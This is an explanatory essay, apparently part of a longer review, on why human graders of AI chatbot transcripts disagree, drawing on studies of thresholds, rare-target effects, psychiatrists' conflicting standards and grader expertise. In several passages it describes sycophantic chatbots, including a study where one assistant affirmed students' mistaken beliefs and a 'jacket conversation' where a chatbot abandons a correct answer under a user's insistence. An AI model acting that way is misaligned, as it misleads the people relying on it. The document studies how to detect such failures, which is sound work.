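Graders' verdicts sometimes differ in a way that suggests one grader has a higher threshold than the other. In *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently read AI models' answers to harmful requests written in Toki Pona, a constructed language. They judged whether each answer showed that the model had understood the request and was responding to it. Of 105 answers from the model Qwen3-Max, one reader said yes to 26 and the other to 7. Six of those 7 were also among the 26, as would be expected if the second reader had a higher threshold. The two readers agreed on 80% of the answers, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29.

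The same readers disagreed in another way about Gemini 3 Flash. One said yes to 44 answers and the other to 47, but both said yes to only 32. Neither was stricter overall, so asking one of them to relax would not have helped. Jiang and colleagues think that differences in interpretation and plain mistakes both contributed, but they don't estimate how much each mattered. Other teams can check whether most of the answers their stricter grader flags are also flagged by the more generous one.

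### When failures are rare

What graders have recently read can also affect their thresholds. In studies using images, dots and short texts, psychologists found that people can become either less or more willing to flag something when what they are looking for is rare.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) simulated luggage or mammogram screening in the laboratory and found that people were much less accurate when targets were rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the proportion of targets people missed roughly quadrupled when the share of images containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%.

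Two thresholds may affect a grader's verdict. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account in which searchers have one threshold for how much evidence they need to call something a target and another for how long they look before giving up. When targets are rare, searchers need more evidence, but their ability to tell targets from other items stays about the same. Some misses may also be slips, because people get into the habit of quickly answering "absent".

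Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite effect. Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, and judged whether each was blue. After the first 200, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the participants, who began to call purple dots blue. This happened even when the researchers told participants that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or paid them for being consistent.

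The experiment closest to grading transcripts used 240 written research proposals. Participants played members of an ethics board and decided whether each study should go ahead. Those who saw fewer unethical proposals as the session went on became more likely to reject ambiguous ones. Participants whose mix of proposals stayed the same did not show this shift.

Levari and Wolfe later worked together to explain the conflict in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). They analysed judgements from 51 people who classified dots while the share of blue ones dropped from 50% to 10%. People called fewer dots blue when they learned after each dot whether they had been right, and more when they got no feedback. Sensitivity barely changed in either condition.

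The proposed explanation is that people monitor whatever information they have. Without feedback, they notice that they keep answering "no" and may compensate by answering "yes" slightly more often. With feedback, they notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more careful. This caution can also outlast the feedback. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the experiment with shapes, people who had started with feedback did not widen the concept after the feedback stopped.

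The evidence for widening is weaker outside simple classification. Caruso and colleagues note that in search tasks, withholding feedback has tended to remove people's reluctance to flag rare targets but not to reverse it. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* describes a small widening in judgements of symptoms. Both effects appeared in *Hip fracture or not?*, where experts were less willing to report a fracture when fractures were rare and novices were more willing.

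None of these experiments used AI transcripts, so applying them to graders is a guess. Graders seldom learn whether a verdict was right, which would favour widening what they count as a failure. After a hundred blameless conversations, an ordinary thank-you might start to look like flattery. Reading a long transcript is more like searching luggage, where the bigger risk is that the grader stops before reaching a contradiction. Two graders could therefore disagree about a transcript only because one had just read a batch full of failures and the other had not. An AI grader that starts afresh on every transcript can't have its standard shifted in this way.

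Planting many failures in a test set could lower or raise graders' thresholds for calling a behaviour a failure. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, people became less likely to call a given dot blue.

### Different standards of good behaviour

Other disagreements arise because graders want different things from an AI system, and these would remain even if both graders noticed everything and had all the evidence they needed. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, in which three certified psychiatrists scored 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented messages about mental health problems. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it.

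The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes in a calibration session, where they went through the scales, discussed what the levels meant and compared practice scores. They then scored every answer alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows each psychiatrist's average, the widest gap between two averages, and the two measures of agreement. The ICC is the agreement version for a single rater, so it is lower when some psychiatrists score more harshly than others.

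| Factor | A | B | C | Widest gap | ICC | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 1.69 | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 1.25 | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.82 | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.79 | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.73 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
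| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.69 | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.50 | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.40 | 0.295 | 0.209 |

Every factor has an ICC below 0.40, which is poor by the guideline that Jafari and colleagues use. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICC, but only to 0.556 for the best factor and 0.223 for the disclaimer factor. Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. In the field trials for DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis.

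Some of the low ICCs reflect small differences between the answers rather than confusion or conflict among the graders, because most answers scored close to the safe end of the harm scales. The psychiatrists may also not have judged the eight factors separately. Scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91, and Psychiatrist B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90. Jafari and colleagues suspect that the psychiatrists relied on an overall impression of risk.

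The psychiatrists disagreed substantially on every subject, and somewhat more on the most dangerous ones. When an answer risked reinforcing hallucinations, their scores were on average 0.602 points from that answer's mean score on a five-point scale. The average was 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. Jafari and colleagues emphasise suicide and self-harm, though disagreement about hallucinations was as high or slightly higher. The difference between suicide and ADHD is only 0.137 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.024 to 0.256.

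After scoring the answers, each psychiatrist gave a 45- to 60-minute interview. Psychiatrist A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that avoided active harm even if they offered little help. B could fail a safe answer for being cold and generic, because the person reading it may close the chat and never ask for help again. C cared most about cultural context and how little information a chatbot has about the person reading its answer.

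Jafari and colleagues probably have part of their interpretation backwards. They write that high scores on the two harm factors mean more harm, and conclude that C found the answers both more dangerous and less adequate than the others did. But in the rubric in their appendix, a severity score of 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely, and 5 means no foreseeable harm. For likelihood, 1 means near-certain harm and 5 means none. The psychiatrists saw these descriptions beside every answer, and the paper's methods section also gives 5 as the best score.

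If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, C judged the answers safer than any other grader did, but gave them the lowest scores for empathy and disclaimers. C was therefore not harsh on every measure, and a single correction for harshness would make C's harm scores even more generous.

### The dispute over disclaimers

The boundaries factor measured whether an answer made the AI's limits clear and recommended professional help when needed. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), while A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. In the interview, C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. C was surprised by how few did. A was satisfied if an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

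Jafari and colleagues also report that C gave a 2 to 96% of the answers that A scored 4. C gave a 2 to nearly everything, including 89% of the answers to which A gave some other score, so the 96% figure does not show direct opposition. A's score was almost no help in predicting C's.

The alpha of −0.203 needs similar caution. Jafari and colleagues take it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others systematically scored it low. But a constant gap between graders can make alpha negative without that pattern, as in the simulated scores of Dubois and colleagues. Suppose A gave every answer a 4 and C gave every answer a 2. Their scores for the same answer would always differ, while two scores drawn from the whole pool would differ only about half the time. Alpha would therefore be close to −1, even though A and C never disagreed about which answers were better.

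The actual gaps between the psychiatrists' average scores were large enough to make alpha negative. Even if all three psychiatrists rank the answers identically, averages of 3.82, 3.54 and 2.13 make an alpha based on squared differences negative unless the answers' underlying scores have a standard deviation of more than about half a point. The four factors with a negative alpha are also the four with the widest gaps. The ICC for boundaries was tiny but reliably above zero, which would not happen if the psychiatrists had tended to rank the answers in opposite orders.

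Subtracting each psychiatrist's average would therefore raise alpha above zero, but it could not produce much agreement, because C's scores barely distinguish one answer from another. It would also hide the reason for the gap, which is that C was applying a specific requirement that A did not share. This became clear only in the interview. From the scores alone, C looks like a grader with a high threshold.

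The rubric may have contributed to the split. Its level 2 reads "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", which combines two faults that can occur separately. Level 4 requires an answer to state the AI's role clearly and to recommend professional care when warranted. An answer that never mentions being an AI, avoids diagnosis and refers the user to a doctor fits neither level. C could choose 2 because the disclaimer is missing, and A could choose 4 because of the referral.

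### Could the psychiatrists have agreed?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration, or a discussion of each split, would resolve the disagreement. They argue that the psychiatrists had already been calibrated and understood the task, and that longer discussion might produce conformity instead of independent judgement. Discussion can also reveal a correct answer only if one exists, they add, and B noted that "There's no blood test for a good response." They also argue that agreement would require someone to give up a clinical philosophy.

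The worry about conformity is reasonable, but 90 minutes for eight scales is about eleven minutes each, and the session evidently didn't settle the disclaimer question. The study shows that this session with this rubric did not produce agreement. It didn't test a longer session or a clearer rubric, and Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that further calibration might have reduced the differences.

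Part of the dispute is easy to settle, because anyone can check whether a reply says that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. If the rubric had listed these as separate questions, A and C would probably have agreed on both. They could still have disagreed about how serious a missing disclaimer is, but an organisation can decide that and ask graders to apply its decision. The VERA-MH rubric for mental health chatbots, for example, has a written rule on disclaimers, and a psychiatrist can apply a rule like that without agreeing with it.

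Other parts of the dispute depend on facts that nobody in the study had. B's objection to cold answers assumes that they drive people away. A worried that false reassurance could delay treatment for years. Researchers could test both claims by following what users do next, though this would take a long time. The psychiatrists also had to imagine the person behind each message, and B pointed out that two raters may imagine different people. More background about the user would remove some of that variation.

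The remaining disagreement is about values. C's strict standard might reduce over-reliance on chatbots, but it could put off people who have no other source of support. A's looser standard might keep those people talking, at the risk that some mistake the chatbot for a clinician. Even if the graders knew all the consequences, they could still disagree about how to weigh one group against the other.

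The study can't show how much of the disagreement is of this kind. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so we don't know how consistent their own scores would have been over time. The interviews came after the scoring, and people can give a coherent account of scores they gave on impulse. C's requirement is the best-supported case because it matches 332 nearly identical scores. The evidence that A's and B's philosophies determined their scores is much weaker. Because each philosophy was represented by only one psychiatrist, the study also can't separate the effect of the philosophy from that of the person.

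### Disagreement as information

Jafari and colleagues argue that disagreement among experts can be information worth keeping, though many researchers treat disagreement as an error and average it away. They cite earlier studies of other kinds of graders. In one, on whether one sentence follows from another, the most disputed items were often ambiguous. In another, on the safety of conversations with AI, the graders' demographic backgrounds predicted much of the disagreement.

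Averaging the disclaimer scores can hide what the psychiatrists actually judged. If A gives an answer a 4 and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which in the rubric means that the answer contains a partial disclaimer and is slightly too directive. Neither psychiatrist said that, and it may be untrue of the answer. A model trained on the average would learn from a standard that nobody chose. Recording that one psychiatrist requires a disclaimer and another accepts a referral would at least show the developers that they have a decision to make.

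Jafari and colleagues suggest several ways to use the information. Teams could measure agreement on each factor separately and average the scores only where agreement is adequate. Graders could state their clinical approach before they begin, and researchers could record it with each score. Cases that split the experts could go to a person for review, or prompt the AI system to be more cautious. A crisis line could give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits its callers, although the developers of a general chatbot don't know whether its next user will be curious or in danger.

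The objection is that disagreement is only informative if it's stable. If C had scored an answer low because of tiredness, preserving that score would preserve a mistake. Similarly, if a grader passes the jacket conversation because she forgot the first answer, treating her verdict as a minority view about honesty would make the labels worse. Using disagreement reliably therefore requires finding out why each split happened, which takes written reasons or repeat scoring as well as the scores.

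Asking psychiatrists to state their approach before grading would also test whether clinical philosophies drive the scores. If they do, psychiatrists who declare a safety-first approach should score new answers more like one another than like colleagues who put engagement first. They should also give similar scores when they see the same answers again. If neither happened, the disagreement would look more like individual habit or chance, and there would be much less reason to preserve it. Either way, someone would still have to decide whether the chatbot includes the disclaimer.

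## What experience changes

A more experienced grader might notice signs that others miss, want more or less evidence before flagging a transcript, or hold AI systems to a different standard. Only the first is a gain in skill. Experience also doesn't guarantee a shared standard. The psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues were equally qualified, but they disagreed partly because they had different clinical philosophies.

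### Subject knowledge

Machine translation researchers faced this question before chatbots were common. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators score the same English-to-German translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). Seven sets of translations came from machines and three from people. For one of the human sets, linguists had paraphrased an existing translation, changing its wording as much as they could. The table shows the average scores for the human sets and for the machine systems that the professionals rated best and worst.

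| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, first | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.15 |
| Human, second | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.30 |
| Human, paraphrased | 5.04 | 4.32 | 0.72 |
| Best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 1.16 |
| Worst machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | 1.53 |

The professionals were stricter, and the gap between their scores and the crowd workers' was ten times as wide for the worst translation as for the best. Strictness alone would have lowered every score by a similar amount, so the uneven gap suggests that the crowd workers missed faults that the professionals caught. The crowd workers also ranked two machine systems above the human paraphrase. Freitag and colleagues think the crowd workers preferred literal translations, which are easier to check. For Chinese-to-English translations, the crowd workers put a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh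 out of ten, while the professionals put both human translations at the top.

Practice and care, as well as knowledge of translation, could explain why the professionals' scores differed from the crowd workers'. The six professionals had far more practice, scoring about 7,000 passages each, while the 276 crowd workers on the German task averaged about 50. The professionals may also have taken more care. A second group of professionals, who marked individual errors, ranked the systems in much the same order. That supports the first group's scores, although both groups could share a professional taste that ordinary readers lack.

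*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) covers a task closer to judging how a chatbot treats someone in distress. It used 200 text conversations in which one side described a personal problem and a person replied. Three experts in communication, a varying number of crowd workers and three AI models answered a total of 21 questions about the replies, such as how far the reply validated the other person's emotions. The table gives the median agreement across these questions. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.

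| Who is compared | Measure | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The three experts with one another | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.55 |
| The three AI models with one another | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 |
| One expert with another | Weighted kappa | 0.58 |
| The experts' median rating with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weighted kappa | 0.60 |
| The experts' median rating with the crowd's average | Weighted kappa | 0.33 |

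Kumar and colleagues describe the experts as the most consistent group, but by these medians the AI models agreed with one another slightly more. The crowd workers' agreement with one another is harder to judge, because in one of the study's four datasets each conversation had a rating from only one worker.

The crowd and the experts differ partly because they apply different thresholds. The crowd gave higher average ratings on 18 of the 21 questions. Three of the questions ask about faults, such as dismissing the other person's emotions, so a high rating on those is a criticism. The crowd was therefore more generous on at least 15 of the 18 questions about good qualities.

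The crowd workers also interpreted some replies differently from the experts. One reply began, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody goes through. Of four crowd workers, one agreed, one thought the reply validated the person's emotions, one thought it encouraged them to say more and one thought it showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations where the experts' median rating indicated a dismissive reply, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding instead. No two experts ever split this way. Generosity doesn't explain why some graders saw support, because a generous grader who recognised the dismissal would have called it mild.

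The experts and crowd workers may also have had different standards. In one dataset, the people who had described their problems also rated how the replies made them feel. On six of the nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. If a good reply is one that makes its recipient feel understood, the crowd workers may have been the better judges. Kumar and colleagues suspect instead that recipients and crowd workers both inflated their ratings to be nice, which would raise kappa even if they agreed about little else.

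All three experts co-wrote the paper, and one had trained with another. Some of their agreement could therefore come from shared habits, which is a reason to be careful about treating them as correct. Unlike the crowd workers, the AI models were given the researchers' own account of empathic communication and three examples with expert scores. The comparison is therefore better evidence about AI models coached by experts than about AI models in general. People had written all the replies, so nobody in the study was grading a chatbot.

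*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of a subtle AI failure. In it, 24 students with a basic knowledge of machine learning tried to repair two badly built prediction models. Each student had help from one chatbot that affirmed whatever they believed and another that corrected their mistakes. Students closed 49% of the performance gap between the faulty model and a fully repaired one with the corrective chatbot, but only 5% with the sycophantic one.

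Only seven of the 24 described a difference between the chatbots that was related to sycophancy. Five noticed something else, such as the formatting or the tone, and twelve noticed nothing. Some students saw that one chatbot offered fewer ideas but blamed their own questions. They misinterpreted the sign, much as a grader might see the chatbot's changed answer in the jacket conversation and attribute it to politeness.

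Scores on a five-question quiz about machine learning did not predict which students noticed the sycophancy. This is weak evidence that knowledge doesn't help, because everyone in the study was a novice and the analysis included only seven successes. The students were also trying to repair code, and nobody had asked them to watch for bad behaviour. One student told Bo and colleagues that wrong information is easy to spot "if you are well-versed in the field", but a study of novices could not test this.

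### Familiarity with AI output

People who use AI models heavily can become very good at recognising text written by AI. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave nine people the same 60 articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o. Five often used AI models for writing or editing, and the other four used them rarely, never, or only for other purposes.

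| | Frequent users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles identified | 92.7% | 56.7% |
| Human articles wrongly called AI | 4.0% | 51.7% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 4.39 | 4.03 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Threshold, c | 0.15 | −0.11 |

The last two rows are approximate because they were calculated by applying the signal detection formulas to the average rates. The two groups had similar thresholds but very different sensitivity. The people with little experience were close to guessing, but their confidence barely reflected this.

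Their written explanations help show why. The inexperienced readers noticed vocabulary and grammar but misinterpreted both. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which words GPT-4o overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers also took correct grammar as a sign of a human writer, although the human writers made more grammatical mistakes.

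Nine people is a small sample. To find the frequent users, Russell and colleagues started with five readers, one of whom did almost perfectly, and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four did about as well. Their results are better evidence than the first reader's score because the researchers had predicted them from background alone.

Knowledge of this kind can go out of date. Midway through the study, OpenAI released o1-pro, a model that reasons at length before it answers. One frequent user, who had caught 87% of the GPT-4o articles and every article by Anthropic's Claude, caught only 17% of those by o1-pro, and none when the researchers had the model disguise its style. This reader relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The other four frequent users still caught at least 87% of the o1-pro articles, with or without the disguise, so this decline isn't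 inevitable. But a grader who learned to spot flattery from last year's chatbots may be looking for the wrong phrases in newer ones.

Recognising AI text is a different task from recognising AI failure. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, readers could use an article's style to help tell whether a person or an AI had written it. In a set of chatbot transcripts, an AI model wrote both the good and the bad replies, so signs of AI authorship don't separate them. The 93% is therefore not an estimate of how many sycophantic conversations a heavy user would catch.

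Familiarity with a chatbot might still help people spot failures, if they learn how it sounds just before it backs down. Or it might only change how readily they flag a response. Some students in Bo and colleagues' study said that an agreeable tone made them distrust a chatbot, while others found the same tone encouraging. A grader who distrusts every compliment will catch more sycophancy but will also mistake more ordinary kindness for it.

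Bo and colleagues did find one possible benefit of heavy use. The sycophantic chatbot did less damage to heavy users' beliefs about the task, measured by whether they were confident about the right things. The estimated harm was about 22 points for light users and 4 for heavy users, although the difference was only about twice its standard error. Yet heavy users were not reliably more likely to notice the sycophancy. They may have had protective habits, such as asking for alternatives, without being able to say what was wrong with the chatbot. Such habits are useful for solving a problem, but they don't help a grader identify the failure.

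Graders with different amounts of AI experience sometimes work on the same project. For *CAREBench*, a test of child safety, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 parents, some familiar with AI systems and some not, to judge whether chatbots' responses were acceptable. When a second parent independently judged each response to 30 of the prompts, the two agreed 78% of the time (kappa = 0.525). That figure pools both kinds of parent, so it doesn't show whether familiarity made a difference, though splitting such data by familiarity would take almost no extra work.

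### Claimed expertise, training and practice

Projects that recruit graders online often have to rely on the graders' own reports of their expertise. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, shows that these reports can be unreliable. Annotators read Reddit comments containing the word "they" and decided whether it meant several people, one particular person, or an unspecified person, as in "any expert worth their salt". Hartmann wrote the reference labels, and a colleague with expertise in linguistics agreed with them at a kappa of 0.83.

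| Annotators | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers who claimed expertise in English language | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowd workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students who had done well in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

Claimed expertise made no difference. The recruitment site's category was "English language", and Hartmann suspects that many people who ticked it had never studied linguistics. A short test on the task would have been more informative than the tick box.

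The students' lead of about 12 points is harder to interpret. With only seven students, the gap between them and the crowd workers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). The groups also differed in ways unrelated to training. Hartmann recruited the students in person and the crowd workers online, and the students worked in a spreadsheet rather than a web survey. Two of the students had some exposure to the topic from a course on gender and sexuality in English. All the students were non-native speakers of English and all the crowd workers were native speakers, though you'd expect that to have hurt the students, if anything.

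The students don't seem to have led simply because they were more diligent. To simulate choosing good assistants, Hartmann excluded people who scored below chance on the few comments that they could understand only by opening the surrounding discussion, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. The selected group, which included only two of the seven students and 18 crowd workers, averaged 78.5%, less than the students' original average. Some accurate students had presumably failed the check on the discussion items, though with just four such items per person, that could be bad luck.

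Some annotators applied their own standard. The instructions said to count "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many people labelled them as unspecified, perhaps because both words take a singular verb. These were mistakes according to the reference labels, but Hartmann decided that they exposed an inconsistency in the instructions and therefore revised the categories. Knowledge can lower a grader's measured accuracy when the rubric is wrong, and a team that looks only at the score would drop the graders who could have helped fix the rubric.

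None of this isolates the effect of practice at grading, because the students had learned about language rather than labelling. Kumar and colleagues' data contain limited evidence about practice, because the crowd workers for one dataset had received up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 annotations. On whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, these workers matched the experts' median rating better than any two experts matched each other, though a median is easier to match than a single expert's rating. They fell well short of the experts on whether the reply explored the person's feelings, even though that question had the clearest signs of the three in the dataset and the experts agreed on it most. The workers also found a strong expression of understanding in 50% of conversations, while the experts found one in 20%. The training therefore didn't bring the workers level with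 the experts, even on a fairly straightforward question. It is unknown whether the training helped at all, because no untrained group answered the same questions.

Many projects train their graders but report only the resulting agreement. In *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), native speakers of 47 language varieties rated AI responses and reached an average alpha of 0.84. They had screening tests, detailed rubrics and feedback from an expert in their language before and during the work. Any of these could have produced the high agreement, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much came from practice.

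### When experienced readers get bad advice

Experience may matter most when something points the grader towards the wrong answer. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

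| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong, though they did much better than less experienced ones. Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. A test of graders could likewise hide the value of experience if it included only transcripts in which the first impression is correct.

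The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out a weakness in the design: no radiologist read the mammograms without suggestions. Some of the 12 may simply have been hard to read. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the percentages directly to practice because the AI system was simulated.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with commercial AI software. On ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one aneurysm where there was none. The inexperienced radiologists were certain that these spots were healthy 63% of the time when reading alone, but only 23% of the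 time when they could see the false marks. The very experienced radiologists were certain 63% of the time in both readings. For the moderately experienced, the rate fell from 60% to 47%, a change that could be due to chance.

The readings without AI help also show how skill and threshold varied with experience. The rates in this table are per patient, and d′ and c are calculated from them.

| Experience | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
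|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 69% | 19% | 1.4 | 0.19 |
| Moderately experienced | 97% | 30% | 2.4 | −0.68 |
| Very experienced | 97% | 12% | 3.1 | −0.35 |

Sensitivity rose with each level of experience, but the threshold didn't move steadily in one direction. The middle group was the readiest to report an aneurysm and raised more false alarms than the beginners. Each level had only three radiologists, and Kim and colleagues had chosen half the scans because the software had got them wrong, so the exact values mean little. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that more experience makes people stricter or more lenient.

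False reassurance may be more dangerous than a false alarm for a grader looking for missed failures. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which an AI system wrongly cleared some mammograms that showed cancer. The radiologists' median hit rate fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed they spent less time looking at those images. Kim and colleagues tested only false alarms, so their very experienced radiologists might have done worse with false reassurance.

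Elsewhere in medicine, the evidence on experience is mixed. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* used an index on which values above 1 mean that the AI system tended to mislead people about ear infections. The index fell from 1.4 for medical students to 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years of experience. These doctors were also less likely than the students to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI system's advice was right. But in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI system agreed with it.

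People can also recognize what they are looking at and still make the wrong decision about it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists classified breast images and then chose what to do about them. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they followed a wrong AI estimate when making that choice. A grader could likewise see that a chatbot had reversed itself and still pass the conversation because an AI grader had passed it.

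People who check an AI grader's labels are in a similar position to these doctors if they see the label before they read the transcript. None of the medical studies tested this, and reading a transcript differs from reading a scan, but hiding the label until the reviewer has recorded a verdict is an easy precaution. Hiring more experienced reviewers would probably reduce the problem without removing it.

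### The experiment nobody has run

There is very little direct evidence on whether experts catch subtle AI misbehaviour more often than novices. Bo and colleagues studied a real AI failure, but had no experts or graders. Freitag and colleagues compared novices with professionals, but on translations, and Kumar and colleagues compared them on messages written by people. The two groups in the *SafeTutors* project graded AI tutors, but the project compared how much they agreed, not how many failures they caught.

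A better experiment would vary the three kinds of experience separately: subject knowledge, heavy use of AI models, and practice at grading. It would recruit people for all eight combinations of having or lacking each. Some combinations are easy to find. Researchers looking for people who have graded a lot but rarely use chatbots might try exam markers or content moderators.

The transcripts would come in pairs that differ only in whether the AI system fails. In both versions of the jacket conversation, the chatbot would change its answer, but in one the shopkeeper would merely insist, while in the other the shopkeeper would explain that the 20% rise is worked out from the ticket price. With 40 pairs, each grader would read the failing version of 20 and the acceptable version of the other 20, so nobody would see both versions of the same conversation. Another 40 ordinary transcripts would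 make failures less common. Half the pairs should require subject knowledge. If subject knowledge works by helping people notice errors, its advantage should appear mainly in those pairs.

Graders would work alone, without a rubric or an AI verdict, and mark the passage that led to each flag. Each group's hit and false-alarm rates would be used to calculate d′, which measures how well the group distinguishes failures from acceptable responses, and c, its threshold for flagging. If heavy users of AI were only more suspicious, they would have a lower c than other graders but about the same d′.

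The researchers would wait until all 80 verdicts were in, then return to the failures each grader had passed and point to the relevant replies. The grader's response would help show whether they had missed a sign, had a higher threshold or applied a different standard. The researchers should also point to replies in a few acceptable transcripts, to show how often people change a verdict just because a researcher has pointed at something.

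This could be done with 88 graders. Suppose graders catch roughly half the failures, and people with the same background differ in their true hit rates by a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power would then take about 43 people on each side of a comparison. Every grader counts towards all three comparisons, so eight groups of 11 would be enough. At ten minutes a transcript, each grader would read for about 13 hours. Testing whether one kind of experience adds to another would take more people.

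The reference labels would be most trustworthy when the failure is factual, such as a reversed calculation or an omitted deadline. For a missing disclaimer or a cold reply to someone in distress, the experiment could show that experienced graders apply a different standard, but not that their standard is right.

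## Written criteria and rater training

Any organisation can write down what it counts as a failure, even though few can pick graders with exactly the right mix of subject knowledge, AI experience and practice. The rubric can list signs graders might miss, specify how much evidence a flag requires, and set one standard of good behaviour for everyone to apply. Training can then show whether the graders understand the rubric in the same way.

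### The jacket conversation as a checklist

Suppose the graders of the jacket conversation had to answer three questions instead of giving an overall verdict.

| Question | Answer for the jacket conversation |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the model give a correct answer to a question that has one? | Yes. It said that a 20% rise would not undo a 20% discount. |
| 2. Does a later reply contradict that answer, or advise the user to act against it? | Yes. The last reply suggests adding 20% to every sale price. |
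| 3. Before the change, did the user offer a new fact or argument that bears on the answer? Insistence, distress and credentials do not count. | No. The shopkeeper expressed doubt, mentioned fifteen years in retail and repeated the claim. |

Under the decision rule, graders flag the conversation as sycophancy if the answers are yes, yes and no, and they count only what is written in the transcript.

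Question 2 makes graders compare the first reply with the last, which a hurried reader might not do. The rule about counting only what is in the transcript sets the threshold, so a cautious grader can no longer pass the conversation because the shopkeeper might have been working from the ticket price, which nobody mentioned. The note on credentials settles the standard, so a grader who thinks chatbots should defer to experienced shopkeepers still has to flag this conversation, and can raise the disagreement with whoever wrote the rubric.

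The answers also help locate a disagreement. If two graders split on question 2, one of them probably missed something. If they split on question 3, they may understand "a new fact or argument" differently, and the team should clarify the wording.

Some evidence suggests that written conventions can correct a threshold. In *ADAPTS* (2026), AI models rated the severity of depression and anxiety from recorded clinical interviews. They ranked the interviews much as experts did, but their scores were persistently too far from the experts'. Adding the clinicians' scoring conventions to the prompt brought the two closer. Since the models could already tell mild cases from severe ones, the conventions seem mainly to have corrected which number they gave for each level of severity.

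### VERA-MH's first round

The mental health company Spring Health developed VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. An AI model plays a user with a particular history and level of risk and talks to the chatbot. A grader then judges the chatbot on five dimensions: whether it detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and stayed within the limits of what an AI system should do.

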